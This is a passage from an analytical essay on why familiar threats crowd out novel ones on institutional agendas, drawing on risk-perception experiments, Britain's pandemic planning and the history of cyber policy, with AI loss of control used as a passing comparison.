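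A 2005 U.S. congressional committee report argued that the country needed a separate grant process for terrorism, so that this new mission would not weaken its ability to deal with other disasters. Separate budgets prevent one programme from taking another's money, but both may still need the same firefighters.

If terrorism did displace attention to anything, it was to hurricanes, the more familiar threat. Hurricanes come every year and American emergency managers had decades of practice with them, while an attack on the scale of September 11 had happened once. In that case, recent shock and political priority outweighed long experience, so limited attention does not always favour familiar threats.

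### Where the limits bind

Crowding out is most likely where threats compete directly for a resource that is fixed in the short term, such as front pages, leaders' working days or the hours of trained staff. A shock can take over any of these within days, faster than anyone can expand them. Money is more flexible after a shock, because a legislature can add to the total. But in an ordinary year with a fixed budget, a new post for one threat usually means one fewer for another.

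The supply of experts is somewhere in between. A government can hire people this year, but training a specialist may take five or ten years. If it suddenly doubles spending on one kind of expert, some will come from neighbouring fields. American microbiologists raised this possibility when biodefence funding for their subject rose sharply. How much this affects a novel threat depends on whether it needs the same people. An AI company that expands its biological testing will mostly hire biologists, who wouldn't otherwise have been studying loss of control. But its biological and loss-of-control tests may need the same engineers, the same computers and the same few weeks before a model's release. If those weeks are fixed, one set of tests may still displace the other, even after a large increase in the safety budget.

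## Does familiarity raise a threat's rank beyond its size?

A familiar threat may rank high simply because it is dangerous, so a high rank alone doesn't show bias. To detect bias, researchers need a threat whose true size they know, or one whose size stays the same while people's concern about it changes. Researchers studying individuals have found several such threats. Institutions are harder to test because nobody knows the true chance of a pandemic or a runaway AI system.

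### What people remember

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters.

In another experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings named 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others named famous men and less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group wrote down the names they could remember. On average they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous people but only about eight of the 20 others.

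Tversky and Kahneman discussed events that seem unique only at the end of the paper, where they speculated beyond what their ten experiments had tested. They suggested that people judge such an event by trying to think of a story that leads to it. If no story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, and once people have one convincing story, they find it harder to think of others. If so, an official who pictures an AI takeover as a robot uprising, a case of what Bostrom called good-story bias, may never picture a slower one. But a story can also make a novel threat seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman expected a vivid film about an accidental nuclear war to have this effect, although no such war had ever happened.

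Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) applied the idea to causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, pairs drawn from 41 causes and asked which cause in each pair killed more people in the United States. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of students and 23% of League members chose strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

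In a later experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. The researchers told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, to give them a sense of scale. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so the fairest comparison is between causes that killed similar numbers. The table gives the average (geometric mean) estimates of those 40 people and the number of deaths a local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975.

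| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Extreme cold | 334 | 468 | 0 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |

In each pair, the more dramatic cause killed fewer people but got a much higher estimate. Newspaper coverage may not be the cause of these errors, because violent deaths could attract reporters and be memorable to readers for the same reason. More recent research has found only limited support for the idea that people's errors resemble those of the media. Whatever the source of the errors, explaining it to people did not help them correct their answers.

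These people did not favour threats that society knew how to handle. Diabetes had specialist doctors, blood tests and insulin, yet the same group's average estimate of its annual death toll in the United States was about 2,100, when the actual toll was almost 39,000. A threat can be easy to forget even when there is a complete template for handling it. The experiments also provide little evidence about structurally novel threats, because Lichtenstein and colleagues left out obscure and unfamiliar causes of death.

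Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of flood insurance policies in American communities for 18 years. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy this insurance from a federal programme, and the price doesn't go up if their home floods. Over the period, 92% of the counties in the data were hit by at least one of 643 large floods. After a flood, the number of policies per person rose by up to 9%. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect.

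People who used the whole flood record would not behave like this. Suppose two towns each had ten floods in the past 50 years, and one of them floods again the next year. The records are now 11 floods in 51 years and ten in 51, so the yearly risk looks 10% higher in the town that just flooded. If neither town floods in the next nine years, the records will be 11 in 60 and ten in 60, which is still a 10% gap. Real homeowners' extra concern had disappeared by then. Gallagher also simulated homeowners who learned from 50 years of floods, and the simulation could not reproduce the rise and fall in policies.

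Communities that stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded community also bought more flood insurance. The increase was a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Stations ran about three times as many flood stories when a large flood hit their area, so a threat can become more prominent for people who have only heard about it.

The decline after a flood may happen because residents forget it, or because they move away and sell to people who never saw it. The number of policies fell back faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. An office whose staff change every few years could lose its knowledge of past events in the same way, even if no individual forgets anything.

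### Dread of the unfamiliar

Research on nuclear power found that people can worry a lot about a technology that has killed few people, which suggests they don't go only by remembered deaths. *Perception of risk* (Paul Slovic, 1987) reviews work in which students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, while the professionals ranked it 20th and rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power as riskier than the other groups did.

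The students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 for deaths in an average year. They worried instead about how many people it might kill in a disastrous year.

Slovic and his colleagues also asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether the victims can control them, whether scientists understand them and whether the harm is delayed. The characteristics fell into two main groups. "Dread risk" combined lack of control, possible catastrophe, fatal consequences and a feeling of dread. "Unknown risk" combined whether a hazard was new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk but low on dread risk, and people were not especially afraid of them.

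Dread predicted how risky a hazard seemed much better than unfamiliarity did. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists difficulty of understanding and unanswered questions among the things that increase fear. But Slovic's results suggest that these matter most when people can also imagine a catastrophe. Loss of control would probably score high on both dread and the unknown, at least in scenarios that end in human extinction.

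Unfamiliarity more clearly affected how people reacted to accidents. A train crash can kill many passengers without changing how people view trains, because they think they understand how trains fail. A much smaller accident in an unfamiliar system may look like a warning of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and much greater opposition to nuclear power in the United States.

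It is harder to say whether people overrated nuclear power. The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in an ordinary year, which leaves out disasters that have not happened. The public may have exaggerated the chance of a disaster, but the professionals may have given it too little weight. Slovic's work is strong evidence that novel hazards can cause great concern, but weaker evidence that the concern is excessive.

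The research on memory and the research on dread are compatible if they describe different steps. People have to think of a threat before they can decide how much it worries them. Suppose 80 of 100 officials think of pandemic influenza without a prompt, and each gives it five points out of ten for concern. Only 20 think of loss of control, but each gives it nine. Influenza gets 400 points and loss of control gets 180. If all 100 officials instead score both threats from a list, and the rest give the same scores as their colleagues, influenza gets 500 points and loss of control gets 900.

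Novelty could therefore make a threat less likely to come up and more alarming once it does. Slovic's participants worked from a list, so they could not overlook nuclear power. Officials drawing up next year's programme may have no such list, but a focusing event can bring a novel threat to their attention. Even a small accident may be enough if people don't understand the system involved.

### Which AI risks move people to act

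Polls about AI show a similar difference between the concerns people report when asked and the ones they rank highest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI as a whole ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

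Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least motivating of four messages chosen at random.

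Of the six themes, jobs did best, children did very well, and weapons did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth.

The message about weapons beat the one about extinction, as one would expect if people respond more to threats they know. But the message about children concerned a new kind of harm, with few laws or procedures to deal with it. In focus groups, participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Parents and grandparents could easily imagine this, and it had already happened to children named in the news. Publicised cases seem to have mattered more than long familiarity with the type of threat.

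Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that either tendency affects messages about AI. Extinction is also less likely than job losses, further off and harder for one voter to influence, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of extinction's novelty.

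Like the polls that Zhu used, the format forced a trade-off, so the test measures which message a campaigner should choose, not how frightened people are or how much attention they think each threat deserves. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a subject, and one unusual message pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. The test also took place before the AI agent incidents of 2026, which gave people concrete cases to consider.

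### Britain's plan for influenza

Institutions can employ experts, keep records and compare threats systematically, which should correct some of these errors. Britain did all three, but Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had still "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

By the mid-2000s, the British government treated pandemics as a matter of national security. It ranked influenza as the country's most serious potential civil emergency from its first National Risk Assessment in 2005 onward. Influenza had caused three major pandemics in the twentieth century, so officials put the chance of another at about 3% a year. In their worst case, half the population would fall ill and 750,000 people would die.

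The assessment had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases other than influenza. Hallett compares the two worst cases in three successive editions.

| Edition | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
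| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with COVID-19. That was a little over a quarter of the 2019 worst case for influenza, but more than a thousand times the worst case for any other new disease.

The low figures came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774. The virus seldom infected people without making them ill. In 2013, the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that another emerging disease was likely, but said it could not estimate the impact. The health department still based its worst case on SARS alone. People on flood plains made the same mistake when they assumed that no flood could be worse than the last one.

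The format of the assessment made this more damaging. Officials grouped similar risks around a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to be severe but plausible. They assumed the influenza scenario would represent every kind of pandemic, and the other entry implied that a different disease would stay small. Planners could reasonably conclude that they didn't need a separate plan for a large pandemic of any other disease. An official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already expressed concern that people might treat a worst-case scenario as a prediction.

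A low probability doesn't explain the omission. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. Even a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a pandemic from some other virus would have been about a hundred times that threshold over five years.

The choice of scenario then shaped the equipment and skills that Britain had in 2020. Planners treated widespread infection as inevitable and concentrated on coping with mass illness. They did little to prepare for stopping the spread, and Britain had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could quickly expand. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought it was also sensible to plan for when prevention fails. The government's only pandemic strategy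 dated from 2011, and ministers virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

Between 2008 and 2019, successive British risk assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry repeatedly asked for this plan but never received it. It obtained only an interim plan that the Health Protection Agency wrote in 2003 and an internal document about MERS, another coronavirus, that Public Health England wrote in 2014. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. A threat can therefore be listed in a risk register and assigned to an office, and still lack any rehearsed response.

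### One department for one emergency

Britain used a lead-department model, in which one ministry plans for each kind of emergency and coordinates the response. The health department was responsible for pandemics. A known threat therefore has a ministry responsible for it, and this works reasonably well when that ministry can make most of the necessary decisions. For influenza, the health department could plan for hospital beds, medicines and vaccines.

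A lockdown also involves schools, borders, wages and policing, which belong to other ministries. If the health department's scenario doesn't include closing schools, the education ministry has little reason to plan for it, and neither ministry is obviously failing at its job. The response to an unexpected kind of crisis can stall while each ministry waits for another to define the problem. Hallett found that planners had neglected how one emergency can set off others, including through the government's own response, and recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country.

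The same difficulty could arise if an AI system escaped control, since the ministries for technology, energy, defence and policing might all have to act.

### Whether influenza was a reasonable bet

The officials' focus on influenza was defensible. Experts across the Western world regarded it as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Whitty told the Inquiry that it was still the biggest predictable danger from a pathogen. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people worldwide, and those of 1957 and 1968 killed more than a million each. Before 2020, SARS and MERS had together killed fewer than 2,000.

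Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said that no government could plan for everything. The system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly to whatever happened. She said that preparing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many staff, and that her office "did not realistically have the capacity". Some government departments went further and described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

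Hallett accepts that putting influenza first was understandable but rejects the defence that Covid-19 was a black swan, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The pandemic of 1889 to 1894, usually known as Russian flu, may have been a precedent. It killed about a million people worldwide, including 132,000 in the United Kingdom, and researchers are unsure whether influenza or a coronavirus caused it.

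Influenza's rank and the size of its lead over other viruses should be judged separately. Suppose influenza had a 3% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, and all other viruses together had a 1% chance of causing an equally deadly one. Influenza would deserve first place. But the chance of at least one pandemic from another virus within 20 years would be about 18%, and if preparation worked equally well against both, there would be a good case for devoting about a quarter of it to the other viruses. Officials could have ranked influenza first and still planned for a large pandemic of something else. Their worst mistake was in the second entry, where they gave a figure of 200 deaths without the knowledge to support it.

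Hindsight makes this mistake look more obvious than it was, since the Inquiry examined the one new disease that became a pandemic. But the warning about worst-case scenarios after swine flu came ten years before COVID-19, and the expert committee had explicitly declined to estimate the impact.

Hallett also agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering that officials should not set priorities mainly by likelihood, because they often can't estimate it with confidence. Relying less on likelihood would help novel threats get onto risk agendas, but officials would still need to judge it roughly to choose among countless possible disasters.

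The British case also does not clearly show one threat taking resources from another. Hammond's remark about capacity suggests that time for other scenarios was short, but the Inquiry does not identify staff who moved from coronaviruses to influenza. The clearer problem was that officials thought one plan covered both. More staff would not have fixed this if they had also copied the same scenario. Scotland's 2018 risk assessment, for example, was largely the British one with Scottish population figures.

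COVID-19, like any disease caused by an unknown pathogen, was also less novel than loss of control. Britain's failure shows that even a new threat of a known kind can fall outside the plans. Since 2022, the government has included more general pandemic scenarios in its risk assessment.

### What the Davos survey ranked

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveys several hundred executives, officials and academics each year for its *Global Risks Report*. In the 2015 edition, published soon after the worst months of the West African Ebola epidemic, infectious disease ranked second for potential impact. A year later it was no longer in the top five. In the January 2020 edition, published just as COVID-19 was beginning to spread, it ranked tenth for impact and was not among the ten most likely risks.

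Infectious diseases ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2021. By the 2023 edition, they had dropped out of the top ten risks for both the next two years and the next ten.

The jump in 2021 is poor evidence of bias, because a pandemic was under way and people had learned how much damage one could do. The later fall is better evidence. The virus was killing fewer people by then, but little had happened to make a different pandemic less likely over the next decade. However, because ranks are relative, infectious disease could have fallen because respondents became more worried about living costs and war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Forum also changed its questions between editions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

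Health ministries had offices and plans for infectious disease throughout these years, but the disease's rank still rose and fell, much as flood insurance did. Recent events therefore probably mattered more to these respondents than whether offices and plans existed.

### Separating familiarity from true risk

The flood insurance data come closest to isolating a bias in real decisions, because Gallagher could treat the risk of a flood as constant while people's experience of floods changed. The experiments on letters, names and causes of death also have known right answers. But all of these studies measure the effect of memorable or recent cases, which are only one component of a template. None varies whether a threat has an office, a legal category or a rehearsed response. The British case involves those components, but nobody knows the true chance of each kind of pandemic. The Davos rankings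 and the AI message test also lack a right answer for comparison.

A better experiment would describe two invented threats to officials, with the same yearly chance, the same expected deaths and the same reduction in risk for each million pounds spent. Half the officials would read that the first threat had past cases, a responsible office and a rehearsed response, and the other half would read this about the second. If both groups gave more money to the threat with these features, familiarity would have raised its rank beyond its size. The benefit of spending has to be the same for both threats because, in real life, these features often make spending more effective.

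The researchers could also give other officials raw reports containing signs of both threats and ask them to write their own list of threats. If the threat without a template received as much money as the other in the first test but seldom appeared on these lists, the bias would be in which threats officials notice. A government could correct much of that cheaply by having someone check each draft agenda for threats that no department is responsible for.

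## How cyber risk reached government agendas

Cyberattack is now among the most familiar threats that governments handle, but in 1970 only a few experts worked on it. No agency was responsible for it, no federal law treated it as a crime, and there were hardly any cases to study. In March 2013 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, gave Congress the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which listed cyber first, ahead of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, although no cyberattack had yet caused a national disaster.

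| Date | What moved the threat | Kind of push | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1970 | Willis Ware's warnings | Insider | Security research inside the Defense Department |
| 1983–1984 | The film *WarGames* | Fiction, with an insider's help | Presidential directive NSDD-145 |
| 1988 | The Morris worm | Event | The first response centre |
| 1995–1998 | The Oklahoma City bombing | Link to a familiar threat, which an insider made | A presidential commission and directive PDD-63 |
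| 1997–1998 | Eligible Receiver, then real intrusions | Exercise, then event | A military task force for network defence |
| 2007 | Attacks on Estonia | Event abroad | A NATO policy and research centre |
| 2008 | Malware on US military networks | Event | US Cyber Command |
| 2013 | Many smaller attacks | Events, reported by established offices | First place in the intelligence assessment |

### Insiders and a film

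In the 1960s, people began to share large computers from distant terminals. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked closely with the US military, saw that this would also give outsiders a way in. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), he listed methods such as eavesdropping, wiretapping and copying files, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network.

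Ware then chaired a Defense Department committee, which concluded in 1970 that existing technology could not secure a computer if people without security clearances could reach it over unprotected lines. The department kept the committee's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, secret for nine years. Ware (2000) later wrote that the report had launched computer security within the department. But this happened among specialists, and secrecy kept the warning from voters and most of Congress.

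Cyber risk first reached President Ronald Reagan through the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Ware had advised on the script, according to *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it was released in June 1983. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting, where, according to MEL Magazine, the defence experts tried not to smirk.

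Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016). Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

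The film got the president to ask, but Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had been working on the problem for 16 years. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready. The example also shows fiction's influence in a favourable light, because the danger was real. Films dramatise plenty of dangers that don't exist, and nobody has counted how often a president asked a similar question and was told there was nothing to worry about.

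NSDD-145 gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Members of Congress did not want a spy agency overseeing civilian databases, so in the Computer Security Act of 1987 they made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for most civilian government systems. The film also helped bring the threat into criminal law. A House committee cited it in 1984 when it recommended the first federal law against computer crime.

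In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It slowed or crashed thousands of computers. A common guess is 6,000, or about a tenth of those connected. Administrators had nobody to call for help, and some couldn't share fixes over the network because they had disconnected from it. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency was funding a response centre, known as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University.

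This step had a more direct cause than any other, because the government was filling a gap that the worm had exposed. But the worm did not make computer security a priority for presidents or the public. In 1991, a board of the National Research Council complained that very few people outside the profession had ever experienced a security incident (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009, *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*).

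### How a truck bomb opened the door

On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City with a truck full of explosives and killed 168 people. The attack involved no hacking, but some of the agencies with regional offices in the building kept federal records on computers there. The McCrary Institute's *Reflections on Executive Order 13010* (2021) describes how offices across the country lost access to those files. The preface to Brown's *Critical Path* (2006) mentions the loss of a payroll department among the effects that officials had not foreseen.

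In June President Clinton ordered a review of how well the country protected its infrastructure. The attorney general set up a working group under the deputy attorney general, Jamie Gorelick. In Federal Times' *The wake up call* (2016), Gorelick recalls that most people expected the group to work on physical security, since a bomb had just destroyed a building. Experts from the military and the NSA told the group that anyone could find information online about how to disable communications networks and the systems that control pipelines. Gorelick then told the cabinet in a memo that the group was broadening its scope.

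In 1994, before the bombing, intruders broke into computers at Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research site, and thieves in Russia moved more than $10 million out of Citibank. The McCrary Institute says these attacks led to hearings in Congress and worry in the White House. But they did not lead to a government-wide review. The bombing did, and Gorelick used that review to address cyber threats, although the bombing had not involved them.

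Even then the work almost stalled after the group recommended a presidential commission in February 1996. That summer Senator Sam Nunn arranged hearings on computer security, and Gorelick suggested to the White House that it might be wise to act before she had to testify. Clinton signed the executive order on 15 July, and Gorelick announced it to Nunn's subcommittee the next day. *Gorelick testifies before Senate, unveils new executive order* (McCullagh, 1996), a hostile report written that week, calls her the administration's "chief Net fearmonger". *Executive Order EO 13010 Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1996) lists physical and cyber threats to infrastructure as equals.

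The commission met for 15 months under Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general. It found no evidence of an imminent cyberattack that could cripple the country, but found that the means to carry one out were widespread and becoming more so. In May 1998 Clinton responded with a directive, PDD-63. It assigned a lead agency to each sector, such as banking or electricity, set up a warning centre at the FBI, and encouraged companies to share information about attacks. Implementation was uneven. The directive's advisory council of business leaders never met while Clinton was president, according to the Hoover Institution.

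This was issue linkage, and cyber risk still received attention of its own. The government was working on features of cyber risk that the familiar threat lacked, since sharing details of intrusions with private network owners would have made little sense as a defence against truck bombs. Advocates of pandemic preparedness used bioterrorism in a similar way.

The result depended heavily on Gorelick, though. If the working group had kept to the scope most people expected, the bombing would have led to barriers and guards, and action on computer security might have had to wait for another opportunity. After the September 11 attacks, some attention returned to physical protection. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported increased interest in Congress, with bills to secure airports, nuclear plants, dams, ports and water supplies. Hansen and Nissenbaum think September 11 increased attention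 to computers as well, so physical and computer security weren't simply competing for attention.

### Exercises in place of disasters

Officials had no cyber disaster to point to, so in June 1997 the Defense Department simulated one in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which NSA staff played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Martelle (2018) describes the exercise in *Eligible Receiver 97*, using documents the department had recently declassified. The hackers first targeted the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities, then attacked military networks using ordinary equipment and tools available on the internet. They seriously disrupted commanders' ability to direct their forces. The NSA team's chief targeting officer said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although the attackers had used only about 30% of what they had prepared.

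The exercise also had a physical part that was kept from the public for two decades. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii. The planners had thus combined the unfamiliar threat of cyberattack with events that the officers already knew how to think about.

Some of the most useful findings were about organisation. A Marine general observed that during an attack it was hard to tell a criminal from a hostile state, and therefore hard to know whether the police or the military should respond. Bendrath's *The Cyberwar Debate* describes the same difficulty more broadly, noting that the weapon was software, the attacker could stay hidden throughout, and it was unclear which agency should be in charge.

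In February 1998, intruders broke into Defense Department servers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. The culprits were two California high school students, as the National Security Archive notes. That December, the department created a joint task force to defend its networks.

An exercise can replace a disaster because it lets decision makers experience a failure themselves without anyone dying. It gives them something close to a real case for the "past cases" part of a template. But its designers choose the attackers' skill and motives, so it can show that a system is vulnerable without showing how likely an attack is. Solar Sunrise supplied part of the missing evidence because it was a real break-in, but the two teenagers involved were far less capable than an enemy who could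 shut down a country. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the government's evidence for such an attack was "shaky at best".

Other experts doubted that rehearsals would be enough. At a Senate hearing that May, the computer scientist Peter Neumann warned that it might take an event on the scale of Chernobyl to make people sufficiently aware of the danger (U.S. Senate, *S. Hrg. 105-614*). No such event had occurred when cyber reached first place in 2013.

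### A borrowed disaster

Advocates also compared the threat of cyberattack to Japan's surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet in 1941, which killed about 2,400 Americans and brought the country into the Second World War. The security consultant Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's *Winn Schwartau*. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* says the director of the CIA used it in June 1996 and Gorelick repeated it at Nunn's hearing a month later.

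The disasters to which people compared cyberattacks changed with the news. In September 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina, a congressman warned of a cyber equivalent of the storm, and Route Fifty's *'Did you hear...'* (2005) joked that everyone could now retire "digital Pearl Harbor", but the phrase stayed in use. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced it through 25 years of American debate and found that it nearly always meant physical catastrophe after an attack on infrastructure. Government officials used it most, and news media usually repeated their warnings uncritically.

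Hansen and Nissenbaum explain why the phrase was so useful. They build on the work of the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars who use the term "securitisation" for persuading an audience to treat something as a threat to its survival, and so to accept urgent or unusual measures. For most threats, speakers can point to a past case, as Cold War strategists could with Hiroshima. Cybersecurity advocates had no past disaster to cite, so they combined a historical analogy with scenarios in which one attack almost instantly brings down banks, power, transport and the armed forces. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this "hypersecuritization".

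The lack of precedent both hurt and helped these advocates. Critics could accuse them of exaggerating, but nobody could prove that the scenarios were impossible, and ignoring a true warning would have been terrible. Everyday experience also made the scenarios more believable. People who have had their credit card details stolen online may find it easier to imagine foreign hackers looting a bank.

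In 1998, leading Copenhagen School scholars wrote that the Pentagon's attempt to present hackers as a security threat had no wider effects on security. In 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that the attempt had succeeded, citing Clinton's commission, President Bush's 2003 cybersecurity strategy and a new NATO-backed centre in Estonia.

Myriam Dunn Cavelty reached a similar view in *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008). Dunn Cavelty regards cyber threats as largely unsubstantiated, and attributes their place at the top of the agenda to "threat frames", which are shared ideas about what counts as a threat and how to respond to it. Officials who picture Pearl Harbor, for example, will expect a sudden attack by a foreign enemy, and will probably want the armed forces to deal with it.

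### From Estonia to first place

Attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic in April and May 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. They knocked out the sites of the president, parliament, several government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. The *New York Times* called the attacks the first real war in cyberspace. Estonia's allies would not treat them as an armed attack that obliged them to defend the country, partly because nobody could trace the attacks to the Russian state. Within a year, though, NATO had adopted a policy on cyber defence and backed a research centre in Tallinn.

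The attacks did little damage. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) reports that a scientist at that same centre later described the immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent". Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that the attacks got so much attention because they resembled scenarios officials had been describing for 15 years. Those warnings had prepared people to see an hour without online banking as a small example of something much worse.

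American officials had a more serious case of their own in 2008. Malicious software, probably from an infected USB drive plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, spread through the US military's networks, including classified ones. The clean-up took about 14 months. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, later called it the most significant breach of American military computers ever. In June 2009 the defense secretary ordered the creation of Cyber Command. Martelle traces the command back through a series of reorganisations to Eligible Receiver and the 1998 task force. Both origins are plausible, since the breach gave officials a reason to expand offices that already existed.

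Several further attacks preceded Clapper's 2013 assessment. The Stuxnet worm had destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, an attack in August 2012 had disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and floods of traffic had repeatedly disrupted American banks' websites. The assessment listed the cyber threat first, although the agencies saw only a remote chance that a cyberattack in the next two years would cause long and widespread disruption to American infrastructure.

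Although cyber threats came first on the list, the agencies planned to spend $4.3 billion on cyber operations that year and $17.2 billion on combating terrorism, according to the intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked to the *Washington Post*. The comparison is rough because the cyber figure includes attacks on other countries' computers and leaves out much of what the armed forces spent on their own networks. Even so, a study of budgets would have ranked the two threats differently from a study of speeches.

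### What the analogy cost

Lawson mainly objects that disaster scenarios steer policy towards "the narrowest and least likely" part of the problem. Even if hackers could take down critical infrastructure, he argues, historical evidence suggests that society wouldn't collapse. Air force theorists in the 1920s believed that modern economies were so interdependent that bombing would quickly paralyse them, and the Second World War proved them wrong. People in disasters also usually help each other and rarely panic. On September 11, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in a mostly improvised evacuation.

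Later cyberattacks have broadly supported Lawson's argument. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. The attack happened during a war, when the attackers had strong reason to do as much damage as they could.

Planners who expect a sudden military blow may pay too little attention to espionage, crime and insecure software. Lawson notes that espionage was the main American worry in the 1980s, before attacks on infrastructure replaced it in the 1990s. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the focus on infrastructure had created a "cyber Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019), an essay by Lawson and Middleton, quotes him to explain why the United States was focused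 on the wrong threat in 2016, when Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails. The government responded by declaring election systems to be critical infrastructure. This covered voting machines and voter databases, but it would not have protected the party's emails.

The Pearl Harbor analogy fits insecure software worst of all, because the companies that sell it are partly at fault, and an audience thinking about Pearl Harbor will look for an enemy. It took until 2023 for a national strategy to propose making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Arquilla (2012), in *Panetta's Wrong About a Cyber 'Pearl Harbor'*, objected to the analogy on military grounds, arguing that cyberspace has no "Battleship Row", no single place where an enemy could destroy so much at once.

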